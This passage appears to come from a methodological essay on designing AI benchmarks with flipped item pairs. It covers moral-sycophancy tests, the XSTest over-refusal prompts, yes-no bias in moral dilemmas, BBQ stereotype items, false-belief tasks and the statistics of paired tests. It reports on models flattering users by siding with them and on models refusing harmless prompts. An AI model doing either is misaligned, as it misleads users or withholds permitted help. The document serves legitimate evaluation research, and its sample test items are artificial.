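In one pair, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother for going out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers" without making dinner. The two questions are about different actions, so a fair judge could clear both people, finding the anger understandable and the mother entitled to an evening out. The mother's version also includes a reason for going out that the teenager's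 lacks.

The forum has separate verdicts for conflicts in which everybody or nobody is at fault, but the test allows only two answers. A judge who thinks neither party was at fault has to clear both narrators, which counts as sycophancy.

Retelling a post can also distort it. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Counting only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Some of the apparent sycophancy was therefore probably a reasonable response to a story that left out the evidence against its narrator.

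An experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests the same thing. They rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute, and scores changed little. GPT-4o went from 40% to 35%, Llama-3-8B from 68% to 64%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 67% to 68%. If the models had cleared narrators mainly to please the user, scores should have fallen considerably. The models seem to have responded largely to how the story was told, although they may still have taken the main character to be the user.

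The way a story is narrated can change a model's verdict even when the story is still told from the same side. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 posts from the same forum in two ways, as a first-person account without the forum's jargon and as a third-person story about "the main person". Both versions kept the facts and the poster's side of the story. Four models from 2024 and 2025 changed their verdict in 24.3% of cases, compared with 7.5% after small edits, such as removing a sentence, and 4% to 13% when asked the same thing again. The models could choose among five verdicts, so some of these changes were minor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that a change of perspective can alter the social situation a reader infers, so a changed verdict isn't always a mistake.

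A cleaner design includes both accounts in every prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, swap only which party is "me" and the order of the accounts. The facts stay the same, so a fair judge has to side with the same person both times, and a judge that always favours the user contradicts itself in every pair. The two models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, tended to favour the user. This bias was much weaker when the models had access to the verdict of a copy of themselves that hadn't been told which party was the user. The design is somewhat less realistic, since people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel rarely supply the other side's account.

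The direction of the bias can also depend on whether siding with the user harms someone else. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) presents a bet between the user and a friend, so the friend loses if the model sides with the user. All four models tested favoured the user when nobody else was affected. When a friend stood to lose, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large overcompensated and leaned against the user.

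Opinions are easier to flip than stories, because there are no facts to retell. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told Llama-3-8B-Instruct "I think cats are better than dogs" and asked whether it agreed, and did the same with the opposite opinion in a separate conversation. A model that always agrees says "yes" to both. On 7 of 25 topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, averaging 93% agreement on those topics. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, which would look just as sycophantic in a one-sided test, but it mostly rejected the reverse, so it seems to have a stable preference for books.

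Buchan then tried to reduce the sycophancy by *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations while it writes. This cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test made only of opinions the model ought to resist would not have revealed this side effect.

### Harmless requests with harmful partners

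A model can avoid helping with anything dangerous by refusing many requests, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this with 250 harmless prompts in ten categories and 200 harmful ones, made by changing the harmless prompts as little as possible. In one pair, the harmless prompt is about killing a computer process and the harmful one is about killing a person. Other harmless prompts contain words with a second, dangerous meaning, or mention violence in a safe context.

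A model that complies with everything gets all the harmless prompts right, so the test also needs their harmful partners. Over all 450 prompts, this model scores 56%, and a model that refuses everything scores 44%. The scores differ because 50 of the harmless prompts have no partner. On the 200 complete pairs, each model would get 50% of the prompts right but would never get both prompts in a pair right. A filter that refuses any prompt containing an alarming word would do the same if both prompts in each pair contained such a word.

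In signal detection terms, refusing a harmful prompt is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Making a model more cautious tends to raise both rates. A developer can therefore present a more cautious model as progress in safety by reporting only the hit rate, or a more permissive one as an improvement by reporting only the false alarm rate.

The correct responses are less open to dispute here than in family quarrels, because XSTest was designed to pair harmless prompts with clearly unsafe ones. It therefore provides little evidence about borderline requests, on which developers' policies differ. Each prompt is a single English sentence, and the changed words often reveal the answer, so a program with a list of things that can harmlessly be "killed" would do well on some of the pairs. The harmful prompts are meant mainly as a check on the harmless ones, not as a full test of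 safety, and *aiXamine* (2025), a broader collection of safety tests, includes them in the same role.

### Approving and opposing the same choice

Someone who approves of a decision should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose it?". Cheung, Maier and Lieder put such questions about moral dilemmas to language models in 2025. Huang (2026) recounts in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that the models gave the same answer to both versions far more often than people do.

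The reworded pair resembles a reverse-worded questionnaire item, and a little arithmetic separates the judgement from the habit. Each of Huang's dilemmas offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping to the rule. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses breaking the rule when this takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

judgement z = p₊ + p₋ − 1,

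bias b = p₊ − p₋.

A model that always says "yes" has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so b = 1 and z = 0. A model that always says "no" has b = −1 and z = 0. A model that consistently favours breaking the rule has b = 0 and z = 1. A model that answers by coin toss has b = 0 and z = 0.

Huang applied this to ten models from 2025 and 2026, using 18 dilemmas for the main results. The largest bias was −0.91, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. When "yes" was printed before "no", the model endorsed the same choice on average 91 percentage points more often if that meant answering "no". With "no" printed first, Huang's formulas imply a bias of −0.49. The average of the two, −0.70, measures the tendency to choose the word "no", and half of their difference, −0.21, measures the tendency to choose whichever option comes last. With reasoning switched on, the bias of −0.91 shrank by 0.70.

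GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed to pass, with a bias of only −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, varying which letter stood for which verdict and which came first. Luna showed a strong preference (+0.42) for the verdict that affirms the question, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. The preference also appeared with other labels, and it fell to +0.22 with more reasoning. In the ordinary format, a tendency to avoid the word "yes" may have offset the tendency to affirm. Or the neutral labels may have brought out a preference that has less effect with ordinary words. In either case, a near-zero result on the yes-no flip doesn't show that a model is free of such habits.

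The choice of dilemmas matters as well. Huang models the two probabilities as

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Here θ is the model's view of the dilemma on a scale from −1 to 1, estimated from ratings, m is the strength of the habit, and s describes how gradually the answers change as θ does. Take m = 0.4 and s = 0.3. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it endorses breaking the rule 79% of the time in one wording and 21% in the other. If it has a firm view (θ = 0.9), the figures are 99% and 84%. The habit is equally strong in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 58 points to 15.

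Testing for a habit requires some items on which the system is nearly undecided, unlike testing whether it can detect a difference, which requires clear items. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias from the wording, which is good evidence that it is not prone to this habit. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small bias is much weaker evidence.

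Huang treats the two questions as opposites, but even here a double "no" is less convincing as a contradiction than a double "yes". A person who thinks a decision was defensible but regrettable might neither approve of it nor oppose it, and would answer "no" to both questions.

One way to avoid the problem is to let models state their decision in their own words and have other models classify it. Huang did this with 23,035 answers. Two classifiers from different model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. These decisions agreed well with the models' ratings of the same dilemmas (median correlation 0.87).

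*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same rewording to a test of whether models give in to pressure. The model judges an action, the user objects, and the model judges again. In half of the yes-no versions, the final question is whether the action was wrong, and in the other half, whether it was acceptable, so a preference for "yes" can't be mistaken for giving in. A control version leaves out the objection, because some models change their answer just because they are asked again.

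### Stereotyped answers that are sometimes right

A model that always gives the stereotyped answer will fail a test in which stereotypes are always false, but a model can also fail that test for other reasons. *BBQ* (2021), a benchmark of 58,492 items about social bias, makes the stereotyped answer right in some items and wrong in others. In an invented example in its style, an older and a younger colleague had a meeting at nine. One question is who forgot it, and another is who remembered it. The options are the older colleague, the younger one and "unknown". Without further information, "unknown" is correct. A second version adds that the older colleague forgot, and a third that the younger one did. Combining each question with each of the two informative versions gives a two-by-two group of items.

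*PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation for Pakistan, gives the usual bias score for items where the text settles the answer:

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name a person) − 1.

The table shows what several answerers would score if the stereotype is true in half of those items.

| Answerer | Accuracy, text leaves it open | Accuracy, text settles it | Bias, text settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
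| Always "unknown" | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| Always the stereotyped answer | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Always the older colleague | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks one of three at random | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Follows the text | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The last three have the same bias score, so the score means little without the two accuracies. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small language models, therefore reports a measure of correct answers alongside it. Training a model to be careful about social groups could push it toward always answering "unknown". Such a model would look ideal on the open items and fail every item where the text gives the answer.

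*BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian adaptation, uses the two questions to separate stereotyping from a preference for a word. When the text doesn't say who forgot, a model follows the stereotype if it answers that the older colleague forgot and the younger one remembered. Naming the older colleague both times indicates a word preference instead, because the model has also credited that colleague with a good memory.

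### True and false beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children have a *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people think. In one story, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn. Somebody who hasn't looked inside reads the label, and the question is what they think the bag contains. The correct answer is "chocolate", but a system that always repeats the label also gets it right, without considering what anybody believes.

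A true-belief version catches this system. If the person has looked inside, the correct answer becomes "popcorn". A reversed version, in which a bag labelled "popcorn" contains chocolate, catches a system that simply likes the word "chocolate". Together they make a two-by-two group:

| | Has not looked inside | Has looked inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled "chocolate", contains popcorn** | chocolate | popcorn |
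| **Labelled "popcorn", contains chocolate** | popcorn | chocolate |

Always naming the label, always naming the contents and always saying "chocolate" each give two right answers in each group of four, so none of these habits gets a whole group right.

The best-known application to language models is a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) recounts that it compared 11 models with children. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that the models couldn't have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

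The controls matter because earlier models often failed them. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman turned two of Kosinski's tasks into eight scenarios in which the person no longer had a false belief. GPT-3.5 passed the original stories but failed the altered ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) swapped the label and the contents and found that some models, including Mixtral 8x7B, answered inconsistently.

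A model that gets every version right must be using the relation between what the person has seen and what is in the bag, but it needn't have a mechanism specifically for beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found a group of attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same heads do this for a photograph that no longer matches the scene, which involves nobody's beliefs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. Testing this from answers alone would require stories in which a person's belief and an outdated photograph call for different answers.

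## Sample size, error bars and the cost of pairing

A test of 350 flipped pairs contains 700 items, but the usual error bar for 700 independent items can be too narrow or too wide for it. An error bar estimates how much a score would have varied if the test had used other items of the same kind. The typical size of that variation is the *standard error*, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For N independent items and an item accuracy A, the standard error is √(A(1 − A)/N).

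### Why partners are not independent

Two items are independent if knowing a system's result on one doesn't help predict its result on the other. Paired items often aren't independent, because they share most of their content. If some pairs are easy and others hard, a system that gets one item right is more likely to get its partner right. Response bias has the opposite effect, because a system that answers "yes" to both items gets exactly one right.

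To see how much this matters, let c₁ and c₂ again be 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, with the two items numbered at random within each pair. Both then have mean A and variance A(1 − A). The system's score on the pair is (c₁ + c₂)/2, and the variance of that score is

¼ [Var(c₁) + Var(c₂) + 2 Cov(c₁, c₂)] = ½ [A(1 − A) + Cov(c₁, c₂)].

If the n pairs are independent of each other, the variance of their average is

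Var(item accuracy) = [A(1 − A) + Cov(c₁, c₂)] / 2n.

The usual formula has only the first term. The covariance is the average of c₁ × c₂ minus A², and that average is the pair accuracy R, so

Var(item accuracy) = (A + R − 2A²) / 2n.

Readers can therefore calculate the correct error bar from a system's item accuracy and pair accuracy, without seeing the individual answers. The four systems below all have an expected item accuracy of 50%, so the usual formula gives each a standard error of 1.9 points on 350 pairs.

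| System | Pair accuracy | Covariance | Variance | Standard error, 350 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0% | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Says "yes" 90% of the time, at random | 9% | −0.16 | 0.045/n | 1.1 points |
| Tosses a fair coin | 25% | 0 | 1/(8n) | 1.9 points |
| Both right in half the pairs, both wrong in the rest | 50% | +0.25 | 1/(4n) | 2.7 points |

The constant answerer has no error bar because it scores exactly 50% on any set of yes-no pairs. At the other extreme, the last system's second answer in each pair adds no information, so its score on 700 items is only as precise as a score on 350 independent items.

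A real system's standard error can be larger or smaller than the usual formula gives. On the 350 pairs of TwinPast, where Yang and colleagues tested memory for earlier video, Gemini 4 Argon got 95.1% of items and 91.4% of pairs right. The standard error of its item accuracy is 0.9 points, slightly more than the 0.8 from the formula. VideoLLM-online, which mostly gave the same answer to both items in a pair, got 40.9% of items but only 0.9% of pairs right. Its standard error is 1.1 points, compared with 1.9 from the formula.

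With two possible answers, the covariance is negative if a system repeats its answer in more than 2A(1 − A) of the pairs, which is 50% of pairs at an item accuracy (A) of 50% and 32% at 80%. Changing the task can move the same model from one side of this threshold to the other. *DominoBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from still images, pairs scenes that differ in what happens to one person. Closed models gave both scenes the same answer in 37% to 76% of pairs when working unaided, but in only 15% to 37% when they were also given the calculation that decides the answer, so no fixed correction could suit both conditions.

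The *design effect* is the ratio of the true variance to the variance given by the usual formula. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as about 1 + ρ(B − 1) for equal groups of B items, where ρ measures how alike results within a group are. For pairs, this is 1 + ρ. The paper defines ρ as the share of variance that lies between groups, which can't be negative. For flipped pairs, ρ must be the ordinary correlation, which can be as low as −1.

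*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that sums the products of deviations within each group. It works unchanged for negative correlation, though the paper's examples all have positive correlation. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the usual one.

### Resampling whole pairs, or something larger

The *bootstrap* gives an error bar without a formula. A program randomly draws as many units as the original test has, with replacement, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval. For a paired test, each unit must contain at least a whole pair, because drawing single items would separate partners and lose the covariance between their scores.

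The resampling unit should often be larger. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) show models photographs together with texts that contradict them. In a flip pair, one item might combine a photograph of a cat with a text claiming a dog, and the other a photograph of a dog with a text claiming a cat. One photograph can appear in up to four items, and if it is hard to make out, a model may fail several of them for that reason alone. The researchers therefore resample photographs and keep all the items for each one.

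The model InternVL3 followed the photograph both times in 52% of 816 flip pairs, with an interval of 48% to 55%. Treating the pairs as independent would give almost the same interval, so the shared photographs seem to have had little effect on it. Each flip pair joins two photographs, so a program that draws photographs one at a time can pick one item without its partner. A safe solution is to treat all items linked by a photograph or a pair as a single unit, provided the links don't connect most of the test.

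Error bars can widen a great deal when they account for pairs that share a scenario. *IBBench-Light* (2026) tests whether models carry out an instruction in a text only when the task calls for it. Its 144 pairs come from twelve base scenarios. A Qwen model completed 97 pairs and a Mistral model 60, a gap of 25.7 percentage points. If all the results were independent, the 95% interval for that gap would be about 15 to 37 points. Resampling the twelve scenarios widens it to 3.5 to 46.5 points, and a test that compares the models scenario by scenario gives p = 0.059. *IBBench-Light* sensibly treats the ranking of the two models as a description of these scenarios only.

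*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) found a milder effect in 1,200 pairs of research proposals. Each group of six pairs shared the same background literature, and resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% without changing the ranking. The effect was much larger in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which has about 45 questions for each maintenance rule. Models' results on questions about the same rule were so similar (ρ of about 0.9) that the full set carried as much information as roughly 130 independent questions.

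Test developers should therefore report how many independent units a test has, as well as how many items. With few units, both the formulas and the bootstrap become unreliable, because the formulas assume that averages follow a normal curve and the bootstrap assumes that the sample represents the full variety of cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against normal-curve error bars below a few hundred data points. Twelve scenarios are far fewer than that, no matter how many pairs they produce.

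### How precise is 49% on 350 pairs?

The best streaming system on TwinPast got 172 of the 350 pairs right, or 49.1%. Each pair is either right or wrong, so the ordinary formula applies, with pairs as the unit:

√(0.491 × 0.509 / 350) = 0.027.

The standard error is 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 54%. Using 700 items as the sample size would give a standard error of 1.9 points, which is too small because the test has only 350 pairs.

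*McNemar's test* is a better way to compare two models than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because it uses the fact that both models answered the same pairs. It ignores the pairs that both solved or that neither solved, since these don't show which model is better. Let b be the number of flipped pairs that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c disagreements is equally likely to favour either model. In large samples, the gap is significant at the 5% level if |b − c|/√(b + c) is at least 1.96.

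The second-best streaming system, MiniCPM-o 4.5, got 162 pairs right, ten fewer than the best. By an exact binomial test, this gap is significant only if the two systems disagreed on at most 20 pairs, with 15 solved only by the best system and 5 only by MiniCPM-o 4.5. Since each system fails on about half of the test, they would have to fail on almost exactly the same pairs. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain. The streaming system ReKV got 96 pairs right, 76 fewer than the best, and that gap would be significant even if the two systems had never solved the same pair.

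A designer can also calculate in advance what gap a test can detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a convenient approximation for the smallest true gap that a test has an 80% chance of finding significant:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.80 × √(d/n),

where d is the share of cases on which the models disagree. For 350 flipped pairs, it gives:

| Pairs on which the two models disagree | Smallest detectable gap in pair accuracy |
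|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 points |
| 20% | 6.7 points |
| 30% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 10.6 points |

Two models that each solve 49% of pairs would disagree on half of them if their successes were unrelated. Closely related models usually disagree less, so the test can separate them at a smaller gap. However low d is, the exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in favour of the same model, to find a significant difference, because five would all favour one model by chance 6% of the time. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that the smallest detectable gap is therefore 6/n, which is 1.7 points for 350 pairs. For a benchmark with 33 tasks, it was 18.2 points, more than the difference between the best and worst agents.

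The smallest detectable gap grows quickly when researchers split a test by topic. TwinPast has 57 pairs about counting, and if two models disagree on 30% of them, their scores must differ by about 20 points for the gap to be detectable. The benchmark *PolyRoute* (2026) has about 26 test items per language, so it doesn't rank systems by language.

A smaller observed gap can still be statistically significant, because the factor of 2.80 includes a margin for chance variation. If the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, about half of tests of that size will fail to detect it. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses this to define a *resolution ratio*, the actual size of a test divided by the size needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one with 80% probability. If the top two streaming systems on TwinPast disagreed on 30% of pairs, detecting a gap of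 ten in 350 would require about 2,900 pairs, and the ratio would be 0.12.

Much larger tests have the same problem. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten for MMLU-Pro on a public leaderboard. Even with 12,032 items, four of the gaps had a ratio below 1, and six did after allowing for the grouping of items by subject. The test is too small to reliably detect gaps of that size, so the models may still differ in ability.

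For item accuracy, the comparison works the same way, except that a model can also score one half on a pair. A researcher subtracts one model's score on each pair from the other's and calculates the standard error of those differences over pairs. If they use the bootstrap instead, each draw should include the same pairs for both models. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) resampled 49 complete pairs in this way.

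### What a fixed budget buys

With 700 items, a designer can cover 700 situations with separate items or 350 with flipped pairs. Pairing therefore makes it easier to miss rare problems. If a system fails in one situation in 500, the chance that the test includes no such situation is 25% with separate items and 50% with pairs.

The number of items overstates the cost of pairing, because editing an existing item can be much cheaper than writing a new one. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) reports paying 20 cents for each edited yes-no question and estimates that writing one from scratch typically costs 60 cents. At those prices, 600 dollars buys 1,000 separate items or 750 pairs. The pairs cover a quarter fewer situations but contain 1,500 items.

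If a partner costs a fraction r of a new item, pairs give a more precise item accuracy for the same money when

(1 + r)(1 + ρ) < 2.

At r = ⅓, this holds as long as the correlation between partners, ρ, is below 0.5. Reviewing makes the comparison less favourable to pairing, since checking an edited item properly takes as long as checking a new one. If review adds 60 cents per item, a separate item costs $1.20 and a pair $2.00, so r rises to ⅔ and ρ has to be below 0.2. Khashabi and colleagues had workers check edited questions twice, first with all versions of a question in view and then with each version alone.

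Their main result is that a model learns more when part of the budget is spent on edits. This result is about training data and doesn't show that an edited test measures ability better.

All-or-nothing scoring can also make it harder to tell two systems apart. Suppose two systems answer the same 400 yes-no items with independent errors, and one has a 60% chance of being right on each item while the other has a 50% chance. The expected gap between them is 2.9 standard errors when scored by item, 2.4 when scored by pair, and 1.6 when scored by group of four. The gap shrinks because the stricter scores treat a pair or group with one wrong answer the same as one with every answer wrong.

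Weak models may get too few pairs right for a useful comparison. On TwinPast, VideoLLM-online got three pairs right and Mage-VL got one. The 95% intervals for their pair accuracies are roughly 0.2% to 2.5% and 0% to 1.6%, calculated exactly because the normal approximation is poor for such small counts. For a system with no pairs right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although a true rate of up to 1% would be compatible with that result.

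This isn't always a defect. Both models got about 41% of items right, roughly what uniform guessing would produce, and they usually gave both videos the same answer. If neither can do the task, there is no reason to rank them. But pair accuracy alone is a poor way to tell whether a weak model is improving, so item accuracy is worth reporting too.

### How one wrong label spoils a pair

Suppose that 3% of the labels in an answer key are wrong and the errors are independent. The share of pairs with at least one wrong label is

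1 − 0.97² = 5.9%,

which is about 21 of 350 pairs. For groups of four it is 1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5%.

Wrong labels can also help a bad system. If both items of a yes-no pair end up with the label "yes", a system that always says "yes" gets the pair right. With 3% errors, this happens in 0.97 × 0.03 = 2.9% of pairs. The constant answerer's expected pair accuracy is then 2.9% instead of zero, higher than the scores of the two weak video models. More generally, if U is the true share of pairs with exactly one right answer and D the share with none, the measured pair accuracy is

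0.97² R + 0.97 × 0.03 U + 0.03² D.

A system with R = 49%, U = 44% and D = 7% would score 47.4%. This 1.6-point loss is well within the sampling error for 350 pairs, but collecting more pairs with the same error rate wouldn't remove it.

Yes-no pairs make some labeling errors easy to detect, because a program can flag every pair whose two labels are the same. This catches every pair with one wrong label but misses pairs in which both are wrong. The check works less well with four options, where a wrong label usually still differs from its partner's. It also can't find an ambiguous question whose label looks normal.

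An error rate of 3% is only an illustration, and some answer keys are much better. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) compared the official answers for exam questions that had appeared more than once. The answers agreed in 99.91% of 31,312 groups of duplicates, and only two of the 27 apparent conflicts were real. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that the examiners repeated each time, so the true error rate may be higher. Newly written pairs have no history of public use, which is a good reason to spend part of the budget on independent review.

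### Choosing a design

Flipped pairs are worth the extra work when a test measures whether a system responds to a specific difference, and the rest of the item probably contains cues that nobody can list in advance. In a test of memory for earlier video, for example, the recent footage contains many possible hints. Pairs are also better for studying how a system fails, because they show how often it gives the same answer to both items.

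A balanced unpaired test is better for estimating performance across a wide range of situations, especially if natural partners are rare or hard to produce. It needs a strong partial-input baseline, and if that baseline scores well above chance, the designer has to fix the items or use pairs instead. Many designers could do both, with unpaired items for breadth and a few hundred pairs on the differences that matter most. The two parts should have separate scores, since they measure different things.

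Open-ended answers suit questions whose answer is short, definite and doesn't depend on a list of options. Chandak and colleagues recommend *answer matching*, in which the tested model is given only the question and a second model compares its answer with a reference answer. They measured how well several grading methods agreed with a reliable rule-based checker on difficult mathematics problems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 even with a small model as the grader. A much larger model that graded without a reference answer scored 0.72. Multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without the options. Running a benchmark with answer matching cost no more than with multiple choice.

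Open-ended questions have to be specific enough that only one answer is correct, however it is worded. "Which of these is a mammal?" doesn't work without its options. Removing the options also leaves any cue in the question intact, so a model can still answer "yellow" when asked for the colour of a banana without using the image. For such questions, a designer can combine open answers with pairing by asking for the colour of a yellow banana in one image and a green banana in another.
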